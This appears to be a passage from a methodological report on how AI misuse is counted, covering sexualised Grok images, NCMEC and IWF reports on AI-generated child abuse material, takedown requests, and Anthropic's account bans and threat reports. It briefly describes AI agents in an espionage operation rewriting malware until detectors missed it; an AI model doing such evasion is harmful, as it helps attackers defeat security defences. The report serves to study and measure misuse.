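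The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images. For a rare category, the interval for the count is roughly the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, which here gives 81 to 121. Each sampled image represents 231 images on X, so the estimate ranges from about 19,000 to 28,000. The sample is far too small to support a figure as precise as 23,338. Halving the width of the range would take a sample four times as large. Even if the sample had contained no such images, there could still have been some on X. The upper limit would have been about 3 in *n*, where *n* is the sample size, or about 700 images.

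These formulas assume random sampling and a correct total. The totals appear accurate: Conger and colleagues got theirs from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and it agrees with the CCDH's to within a few per cent after adjustment for the two extra days. A larger sample doesn't correct for non-random sampling. With 525,000 images, the sampling error of the Times estimate would be about a tenth of a percentage point, but the images came from only seven of the nine days that the estimate covers, and the formula doesn't account for what happened on the other two.

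### Definitions and labels

The CCDH's 65% and the Times's 41% are too far apart to be explained by sampling error, which was less than one point. Part of the gap arises because the CCDH counted men, women and children, while the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's data, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of the CCDH's sample, sexualised images of women made up about 53% of all its images, which would account for about half of the gap.

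The rest of the difference probably comes from how each team defined a sexualized image. The CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Times used one AI model to find women and another to classify images as sexual or not. The second was presumably OpenAI's moderation tool, which the Times linked to. That tool is built to catch rule-breaking content, so it may well not flag a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini. The Times also described its estimate as conservative. Bouchaud's result, restricted to women, is 81% of 53%, or 43%, which is close to the Times figure. The two samples share only one day, so the agreement may be partly luck.

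Differences in definition matter even more for images of children. Bouchaud's 2%, about 400 images, covers everyone the AI model judged to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The CCDH's share was 0.5%. Applying Bouchaud's percentages to 4.6 million images would give 92,000 for the 2% and about 7,000 for the 0.15%. Neither calculation would be valid, because most of Bouchaud's sample period came before the surge, but a careless reader could easily publish the first figure as a count of sexualised children. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) noted that the CCDH's figure of 23,338 leaves out about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

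All three large samples relied on AI models for the labels, and the teams checked those models to very different degrees. The CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and reported an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, so readers can't tell from it whether the model flagged too much or too little. Suppose the score applies to the "sexualised" label. If the model caught every sexualised image, only 90.5% of its flags were right, and the true share was 59%. If every flag was right, the model caught only 90.5% of the sexualised images, and the true share was 72%. Labelling errors could therefore shift the estimate by six or seven points, about ten times the sampling error. If the CCDH had published positive predictive value and sensitivity separately, readers could have corrected for these errors.

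The figure of 101 images of children is better supported, because people reviewed all of them. Their review removed false alarms but not misses, since nobody checked the images that the model had classified as showing adults or as harmless. If the reviewers judged ages correctly, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson later said that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample". That fits the images of children, but the 65% came from an AI model.

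Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and reported that the results confirmed the fractions. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the check could not distinguish 53% from 45% or 60%. The Times reviewed "a selection" of posts without publishing an error rate, and Bloomberg's account of Oh's work doesn't explain how she labelled the images.

### Three million images and the question of consent

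The CCDH did not look at the prompts behind the images, so its figure of 3 million includes edited photographs of women who had objected, images of people who never existed, and pictures that people requested of themselves. AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, pointed out that the CCDH had not said how many images lacked consent. Indicator found that by the second week of January, a sizable part of the visible feed came from adult performers, some of them AI-generated, who were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention.

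An entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless puts the total at around 3 million "non-consensual sexualized images". The text of the entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, is AI-generated. It presents a count of sexualised images as a count of abuse, and anyone who cites it repeats the error and attributes it to the OECD.

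Most of the images may well have been non-consensual. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. But these figures cover every kind of request, and perhaps only a quarter of the posts asked for an image. A better estimate would link each sexualised image to the request and to the photograph that Grok edited, and check whether the same person had posted both. Even this would miss some cases, such as a man who posts a picture of a former girlfriend and asks for the edit himself. Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and a still unknown but probably large share showed real people who had not consented.

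### Repeating the count

Crawls are difficult to repeat, partly because the material disappears and the behaviour changes. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 (WUSF, 2025), so nobody can rerun the study by Han and colleagues. On X, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. A team that began collecting that day would have found about 29 of the 101 and estimated a total of under 7,000 such images. By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had also fallen, from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

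Researchers often can't publish their data. Cui and colleagues released their code but kept the images, since publishing them would harm the victims again. They offer anonymised metadata to researchers on request. Deeptrace withheld the names of the pornography sites to avoid sending them visitors. Both decisions are sensible, but without the site names, outsiders can't check the most important step in Deeptrace's work.

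Access to data depends heavily on the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give public data to researchers who meet certain conditions. In June 2025 the research group AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to study the spread of "nudify" apps. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X refused with a standard sentence it has sent to many other applicants, and did not answer the group's complaint. Apple and Google gave fairly easy access to their app store data, while Meta attached burdensome rules. At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Uneven access can distort comparisons between platforms, because researchers will tend to find more abuse on those that give them data.

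Researchers also face legal risk. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the CCDH published its Grok estimate in January 2026. A larger organisation can absorb the cost of a lawsuit more easily than a doctoral student can.

No crawl covers images that people make and keep in private. X's January restrictions applied to Grok's account on X but not to its app or website, where, according to AI Forensics, users could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. Journalists at Wired saw some of this material only because Google had indexed pages that were not meant to be public. The fall to below 10% on X could therefore mean that people stopped or that they moved elsewhere. Indicator quotes one user who wanted to move, complaining that public requests under women's posts would ruin Grok for making fakes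 and that it "should be done in private groups".

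## Reports to hotlines and takedown requests

Hotlines and takedown services can learn about material that web crawlers can't reach, such as files in private messages and cloud storage, because they receive reports from the companies that host it and the people shown in it. Their totals depend on who looks for abuse, who has a duty to report it, and which questions are on the reporting form. The most quoted total, the number of AI-related reports to the main US hotline in 2025, fell by almost three-quarters after one company checked its own reports.

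### Who files reports

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs a hotline called the CyberTipline and makes the reports available to police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the year's total at 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. The public filed about 170,000 of these, and companies filed the rest, about 99%. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 filed any reports in 2025, and five of them supplied more than three-quarters of the total.

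US law requires companies to report CSAM that they know is on their services. Since 2024 the same duty has covered the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. The law doesn't specify what a report must contain, according to an NCMEC statement quoted in a letter from Senator Grassley (2026). It also doesn't require companies to search for abuse, as Shehan (2026), a senior NCMEC official, said in Senate testimony. A low count can therefore mean that a service has little abuse on it or that the company doesn't look. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of the total, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). That number partly reflects how many people use Meta's services and how thoroughly Meta searches them.

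A report can cover one file or hundreds. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*, the manual for an open-source moderation tool, describes combining everything a user has uploaded into a single report, while Amazon's AI division filed a separate report for each suspicious file, so one person's 50 illegal images could lead to one report or 50. Companies also report the same files repeatedly. In 2025 only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos they sent were unique, and NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The End OSEAC Coalition, which campaigns for a new US law on CSAM, nonetheless wrote of the 2025 total that "each of these reports represents a real child".

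### What the "Generative AI" box can mean

NCMEC began counting AI-related reports in January 2023, and that October it added an option for companies to mark a file as AI-generated. The ROOST manual gives the label a narrow meaning: someone believes that AI generated the file. Companies use it much more broadly. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that she and her Stanford colleagues learned this from interviews with AI companies, other platforms and NCMEC itself. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* puts the number of people they interviewed at 52. A tick in the box can mean any of the following:

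- A user made or shared an AI-generated image of abuse.
- A user typed a prompt asking for one, whether or not the AI tool produced it.
- A user uploaded an existing abuse image to an AI tool.
- The company found an existing abuse image in data it had collected to train a model.

Only the first of these necessarily involves AI-generated CSAM. Companies can explain what they mean in a free-text field, but a company filing thousands of automated reports may leave it empty.

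### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 in the first half of that year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The article, *A.I.-Generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the internet* (2025), opened by describing "a new flood" of material created by AI. A day later the newspaper added a correction, which is quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The correction said that the 485,000 also included attempts to create such material, but this was still wrong about most of the reports.

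NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025), published that September, called the increase alarming but didn't explain what made a report AI-related. It also gave a lower total for the same six months, 440,419. That total can't be reconciled with the company figures in the press, because Amazon's 380,000 and the 75,000 attributed to OpenAI alone add up to 455,000.

Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) provided the explanation on 29 January 2026. Amazon had been scanning data from outside sources before using it to train its models. Its software relied on hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, in this case abuse images of real children. A spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, according to the full Bloomberg article, which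 The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. For six months, people had mistaken a count of suspected photographs and videos of real abuse for a count of AI-generated ones.

Most of the files weren't abuse images. Matching software can accept fingerprints that are similar but not identical, so that it catches resized or cropped copies, and the operator decides how similar they must be. Amazon had chosen a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. In April 2026 Amazon (2026) told the Senate that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports from 2025. They judged 99.60% to be false positives, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and retracted the other 1,093,671. This review also made the first round of corrections out of date. Pfefferkorn's letter and Techdirt had both described Amazon's reports as known CSAM, although each noted the company's admission that many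 were false positives.

Amazon says in its transparency report that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 1,800, a specificity above 99.9%. Even so, only 4 in 1,000 flags were correct, because CSAM was so rare in the data.

The old numbers were still in use on 2 March 2026, when Grassley's letter to NCMEC cited the 440,419 reports as evidence that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing". The same letter cited Bloomberg's article in a footnote.

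### The 2025 total after the retraction

In March 2026, NCMEC put the 2025 total at 1.5 million AI-related reports and broke them down by type of incident. After Amazon's retraction, NCMEC published a lower total. The table compares the earlier and revised versions of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| What the reports concern | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reports without usable details | 1.1 million | – |
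| CSAM that companies said they found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
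| AI's role unknown | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total | 1.5 million | More than 400,000 |

Subtracting Amazon's retracted reports from 1.5 million leaves about 406,000, which fits the new total. But that doesn't explain why the unknown group grew by about 67,000. The earlier categories added up to only about 1.43 million, some 70,000 short of the stated total, and NCMEC has probably now put the leftover reports in the unknown group. That group makes up about half of the revised total.

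The known half of the reports supports very different figures. Only about 7,000 reports, fewer than 2% of the total, clearly involve a user who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's annual report counts 182,000 for offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate it, which also includes the 30,000 and the 145,000. The 145,000 may not all belong in that figure. NCMEC's web page describes these users as employing AI "to engage or alter" a file, while its blog post *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says "to alter or manipulate". A person who uploads an existing photograph to a chatbot without any instructions fits the first description and has probably committed a serious crime, but may not have created anything. If every report in the unknown group were also included, the figure would be about 382,000. A range of 7,000 to 382,000 fairly summarizes what the reports establish.

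Some of the corrections understated the number of reports. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were "very low-volume". She had good grounds, since Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". But NCMEC's March breakdown included more than 300,000 such reports. McNulty may have meant reports about training data, of which Amazon's peers had filed only a handful.

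Reports from sources other than Amazon rose steeply, to 400,000 in 2025. The size of the increase depends on how many of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed in 2024 were counted as AI-related. If all of them were, other sources filed about 36,000 that year, and the 2025 total is about 11 times as high. If none were, it is six times as high. Amazon's published review covers only 2025, so its 2024 figure could also include false positives. It is harder to say how much of the rise reflects more misuse, because AI companies were becoming large reporters at the same time. xAI alone filed over 135,000 reports in 2025, according to a letter from Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, though he doesn't say how many concerned AI-generated images.

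The starting point for long-term comparisons is even weaker, because for most of 2023 the form had no option for marking AI-generated files. The 4,700 reports from that year are therefore probably an undercount. Childlight, a child safety institute, calculated a rise of more than 8,400% in these reports from 2023 to 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). But Childlight warned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

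### AI-generated files that companies don't mark

The same form also leads to undercounting. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies marked just over 11,000. The staff found 14 times as many, even though companies often have information that NCMEC lacks, such as which tool a user had open.

The count of 11,000 files is probably so much lower than the 380,000 times Amazon ticked the box in six months because Amazon sent no files. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash value, so a count of marked images could not include them. The count of AI-related reports was therefore far too high, while the count of AI-generated files that companies marked was far too low.

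The staff's count of 158,000 is the better measure of AI-generated material in the system because trained people looked at the material, but it is probably also too low, since they can label only what they recognise. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, says its analysts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. They don't have that clue when the child is invented or is a victim they haven't seen before. Even if all 158,000 files had arrived in 2025, they would be about a quarter of 1% of the 61.8 million files that companies sent NCMEC that year.

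### Changing the form

Pfefferkorn's main criticism is that NCMEC controls the form and had known for about a year that companies used the box in incompatible ways. She argues that a single company can mislead journalists and legislators about the whole problem when a report of a real photograph in training data looks the same as a report of a new synthetic image. She asked NCMEC to correct the public misunderstanding and to replace the box with options that show what part AI played. She also blamed Amazon, which could have explained its reports in a few sentences.

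NCMEC replied within a day. It said it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to modernise its reporting systems, partly to allow more detailed reports. It added that, however good the form, companies decide almost entirely what to include, and that Amazon had chosen not to give details. NCMEC had learned about the false positives only the week before. Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the separate reporting channel, that the reports would not contain enough information to act on, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. That warning was about missing details, however, so NCMEC could have received it without knowing that nearly all the matches were wrong.

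Both sides are partly right, because the case involved two separate errors. A form with an option for "found in training data" would have fixed the labelling error, since nobody would then have mistaken Amazon's reports for reports of AI-generated images. But it would have done nothing about the 99.60% that were not CSAM. Fixing that takes human review, or at least a published estimate of how often the matches are correct.

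NCMEC could take a step in that direction by splitting its published AI-related totals by whether anyone at the reporting company viewed the file, which the ROOST manual shows a report can already record. Readers could then separate reports that a person had checked from automated matches. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to divide the AI-related reports it sent to police in Georgia by type of crime, and to state how many of them involved schools and how many the police could act on.

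Pressure from the Senate has changed how companies report. By August 2026, Amazon had people checking matches before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon should therefore file far fewer than 1.1 million reports for 2026, even if the amount of CSAM on the web has doubled.

### New duties and repeated reports

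A change in the law can multiply the number of reports within a year or two. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, and raised the fines for knowingly failing to report. Companies filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, the last full year before the Act, and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the Act and regards the new number as more realistic. That seems right, since trafficking is very unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years. It also means the old count left out more than nine-tenths of what companies now report.

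The effect has varied by company. Axios (2025) reported in April that Microsoft, Google, Discord and X had all filed fewer reports to the CyberTipline since the Act became law, which led one senator to demand explanations. The totals don't show whether abuse on their platforms declined or the companies changed how they searched for it or bundled reports. The new reports also vary in quality. NCMEC complained of "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking. Companies risk a fine for failing to report but very little for reporting too much, so a stronger duty to report tends to bring in more weak reports along with the good ones.

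Other movements in the count have nothing to do with abuse:

- **Duplicates.** A technical fault at Meta produced around 3,900 duplicate reports in 2025, a trivial share of its 11 million.
- **Resubmissions.** By 10 January 2026 xAI had resubmitted reports covering 28,255 users, to add details that NCMEC had asked for. Grindr, a dating app, has resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised another 54,000, equal to more than half of its 2025 total. If a count treats these as new reports, it will show a jump caused by better paperwork.
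- **Irrelevant material.** NCMEC found that TikTok, which filed over 3.6 million reports, routinely included content unrelated to child exploitation. Discord sent in adult pornography and gore.

xAI's figures show how these causes overlap. By 22 April 2026 it had filed more than 127,000 reports for the year, nearly matching its total for all of 2025 in less than four months. Those months include the surge of sexualised Grok images in January, but xAI had also rebuilt its reporting software and put more into detection. Without knowing how much content xAI scanned in each period, nobody outside the company can divide the increase among these causes.

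### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The IWF's analysts assess images themselves, which avoids most of the false positives in NCMEC's totals. They find material mainly through public reports and their own searches. The IWF also publishes occasional snapshots of single forums and runs a service for children who want images of themselves removed. Each of these sources produces a different kind of number.

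On a dark-web forum that the IWF examined in December 2025, users could download 202 AI models for making abuse images, including models trained to reproduce the faces of known victims. This count covers one forum at one time, and as with the downloadable models on Civitai, we can't infer from it how many images people made with them.

The IWF's annual total depends on how much the public reports and how hard its analysts look. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. If it hired more analysts or gained access to a busy forum, the total would rise even if offenders produced the same amount. The IWF says AI-generated material is still a relatively small proportion of what it handles.

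The best-known IWF statistic is that analysts identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. This growth rate is unstable because the starting number is so small. The Times article of July 2025 gave two videos for the first half of 2024 and 1,286 for the first half of 2025, a 643-fold rise. By subtraction, the second halves had 11 and 2,157, a 196-fold rise. Whichever multiple is used, the figures support the conclusion that realistic AI video went from almost absent to common in the material the IWF sees.

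The increase also applies only to video. The headline of Gioino's (2026) Fortune article, *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, extends it to all AI-generated CSAM. The IWF wrote in its summary that overall volumes "continue to rise steadily", which is hard to reconcile with a 260-fold increase.

IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512. The 40% in that headline compares six months with twelve. If the second half of 2026 matched the first, the year's total would be 2.8 times that of 2025, a rise of 180%. The latest figures cover still images only, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

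Of the IWF's numbers, children's own reports come closest to a count of victims. Report Remove, a British service, helps people under 18 get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet. It had already received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes these as *suspected* AI or otherwise manipulated images, so some may involve ordinary photo editing. The count includes only children who knew about the image, knew about the service and were willing to use it.

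### Takedown requests

NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for people worried about sexual images taken before they were 18. It creates a hash of each image and shares the hashes with participating platforms, which can search for matches and remove them. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos. StopNCII does the same for adults. Both services create the hash on the person's own device so that nobody else has to see the image, but this means staff can't check whether it is AI-generated or even sexual. People can also submit images they only fear someone might share, so a submission doesn't show that an image was ever online.

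The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name. It requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery, genuine or synthetic, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act created no central register of requests and does not require platforms to publish how many they receive. A national figure would therefore have to combine whatever numbers platforms disclose, and a person whose picture is on five sites may be counted five times. The total would also mix leaked photographs with AI-generated ones, unless every platform asked victims which kind of image it was and the victims knew.

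Some requests are wrong. A person making a request under the Act has to state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, and the Act protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. Platforms therefore have more reason to remove an image than to investigate the request, so the number of removals isn't a reliable count of valid requests. Platforms sometimes disagree even with specialists. Child protection hotlines sent Amazon 676 notifications of possible CSAM in 2025, and Amazon judged 595 of them (88%) to be correct. The share was lower by account, at 133 of 208 (64%). Requests from the public are probably less accurate than those from hotlines.

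Slow removal can also raise a count. NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025. It keeps sending notices about the same content until the platform deals with it, so a website that ignores the first four notices adds more to the total than one that acts on the first.

A hypothetical example shows how much each of these factors can change a total. Suppose 10,000 people have fake nudes of them online. Of these, 30% know about it, 20% of those who know ask for removal, and each person who asks writes to three platforms. They send 1,800 requests, and another 200 wrongful requests bring the total to 2,000. Each row below changes one factor.

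| Change | Requests | Change in requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – |
| The number of victims doubles to 20,000 | 3,800 | +90% |
| Each person writes to six platforms instead of three | 3,800 | +90% |
| A new law raises the share who ask from 20% to 50% | 4,700 | +135% |
| Wrongful requests rise from 200 to 800 | 2,600 | +30% |
| Offenders move to private groups, and awareness falls from 30% to 15% | 1,100 | −45% |

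The number of requests can double because there are twice as many victims, or because people file more requests even if the number of victims hasn't changed. Platforms could distinguish these cases by also publishing how many distinct people made requests and what share of requests were found valid on review.

Amazon's transparency report for 2025 gives both the number of reports of suspected CSAM that the company filed across all its services (1,120,171) and the number that remained after the retraction (26,500). Platforms' transparency reports more often give only one number, and readers can't tell whether it is closer to a count of all reports filed or a count of those that remain after retractions.

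Nothing that platforms could disclose would reveal the 7,000 people in the example who don't know about the images. The share of targets who don't know is likely to be highest for images that offenders keep for themselves or trade in closed groups, and lowest for those that classmates pass around a school. A rise in takedown requests could therefore mean that more of the abuse is happening where its targets can see it.

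## AI companies' bans, threat reports and incident databases

An AI company can find misuse that victims wouldn't report and web crawlers wouldn't find, because every request goes through its servers. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to translate messages to a target, the company has a record even if the target never complains. Most of what companies publish from these records is totals of banned accounts and write-ups of selected cases. Outsiders fill some of the gap with incident databases, which they compile largely from news reports. All of these sources are good evidence that a type of misuse happens, but they rarely support an estimate of how common it is.

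### An eightfold rise in bans

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The table starts with the second half of 2024, which an earlier report covered (Anthropic, 2025). Its last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
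|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Growth in the number of customers could explain much of the rise. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) put the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at 14 times that of a year earlier. Bans rose slightly more over the same period, about 16.5-fold. But revenue is a poor measure of the number of accounts, since free accounts bring in nothing and one large corporate customer can pay as much as thousands of subscribers. Bans also fell by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, when the company was growing fast, so something other than growth must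 also affect the total.

Mass-produced accounts could also explain the increase in bans. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and resellers get around this with networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, and explains that a new account replaces each banned one. If a network keeps 20,000 accounts running and each lasts a month, it adds about 120,000 bans in half a year. If Anthropic starts catching each account within a day, the same network adds about 3.6 million. Three such networks could account for the whole increase, with no more people behind them than before.

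It is unknown whether that happened. The campaigns Anthropic has described publicly are much too small to explain the rise by themselves. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (0.2% of 11.4 million) to copy Claude's abilities, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Many of the bans may have nothing to do with misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it banned accounts for violating its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. The two reports from 2026 also list violations of the terms of service and of the policy on supported regions. A student in China who uses Claude through a proxy for homework help breaks the region policy, and a ban on that student would count toward the same total as a ban on a ransomware gang. The wider description already applied to the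 second half of 2025, so it can't explain the eightfold rise, although Anthropic could have enforced the region policy more strictly in 2026. The change in description does make comparisons with earlier periods unreliable.

New detectors can also raise the total, and Anthropic's child safety reports are more informative about this than its reports on bans. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Over the same period, the methods it described went from hash matching alone to hash matching plus classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise a type of content. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic counted reports instead of pieces of content and gave a breakdown by method. Of 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018, or about 13%, came from a classifier that looks for material not yet on any list. Another 193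 concerned matters such as grooming, which leaves 254 unexplained.

Anthropic publishes no such split for bans. Its totals don't show why the company banned the accounts, how many accounts were in use, how many it blocked before they had sent a message, or how many people were behind them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows a format set by law, but it covers only the parts of Claude.ai that the Act regulates, and only May to December 2025.

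The closest thing to a rate appears in a financial document. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that customers who broke its rules had provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Unlike the ban totals, this figure has a denominator, but it measures revenue rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for most of it. It also covers only violations that Anthropic had found, and the company expects the estimate to change as its monitoring improves.

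### Why appeals don't give the rate of wrongful bans

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, after 398,000 appeals. That is 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed and they were not a random sample. People who lost months of work have a strong reason to appeal, while free users and criminals may just open another account. A reseller with thousands of accounts could also automate its appeals, which would add many hopeless cases.

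The number of wrongful bans depends on two things that Anthropic doesn't publish: how many wrongly banned users appeal, and how many of those appeals succeed. The formula is

wrongful bans = overturned bans ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

It assumes that the company never overturns a correct ban. With 42,000 overturned bans, plausible values give very different answers:

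| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 525,000 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 14.7% |

The trend in overturned bans is more informative than the level. Overturned bans rose about 25-fold from one half-year to the next while bans rose eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. A new detector that caught more innocent people would produce this pattern, but so would more lenient reviewers or an easier appeal form. Anthropic could settle the question by having people review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

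### How companies choose cases for threat reports

A threat report is a company's account of people it caught misusing its models, usually a set of case studies with the names removed. Microsoft and OpenAI jointly published an early one in February 2024 about five hacking groups linked to governments. OpenAI has published more since then, and Google and Anthropic publish their own.

These reports are most useful for showing that a kind of misuse is possible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and when one did, they rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. One well-documented case like this is enough to show that defenders have to plan for malware that AI agents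 rewrite to evade detection.

The cases in Anthropic's threat report can't show how many groups misuse its models, because Anthropic warns that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. Proportions taken from the report need the same caution. Anthropic writes that in a majority of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. Investigators looking for novel cases would likely pick such operations, which could still be a small minority of all attempts to use Claude for hacking. The investigators found only one case involving Anthropic's newest models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, but the newer models had also been available for less time, and the investigators may have missed some cases.

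In January 2025, Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among state-backed hackers. The comparison covers only groups that Google could already identify, so a government whose hackers hide well would rank low however much they used Gemini.

Counting cases doesn't help much in estimating prevalence either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, roughly two a month. A network might be a few accounts run by one malware developer or a scam centre with dormitories, since the report describes both. The number also depends on how many cases OpenAI's staff have time to investigate and write up.

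Adding up several companies' cases would count some offenders twice. After Anthropic exposed one influence operation, OpenAI linked it to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an offender may use different companies' models at different stages of the same operation.

Misuse is also hard to detect. OpenAI found that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, so offenders mostly asked for things that looked innocent, such as a translation, a website or a code fix. Whether such a request is misuse depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in an account's behaviour, which works better on a persistent group than on a lone fraudster who makes only a few requests.

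### Anthropic's 832 accounts

The most detailed public study of misuse on one company's service covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) extracted the techniques from a written summary of each account's activity. They matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, which produced 13,873 observations. The most common specific activity was developing malware, which 560 accounts (67%) had used Claude for. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for "lateral movement", or getting from one computer to others inside a network.

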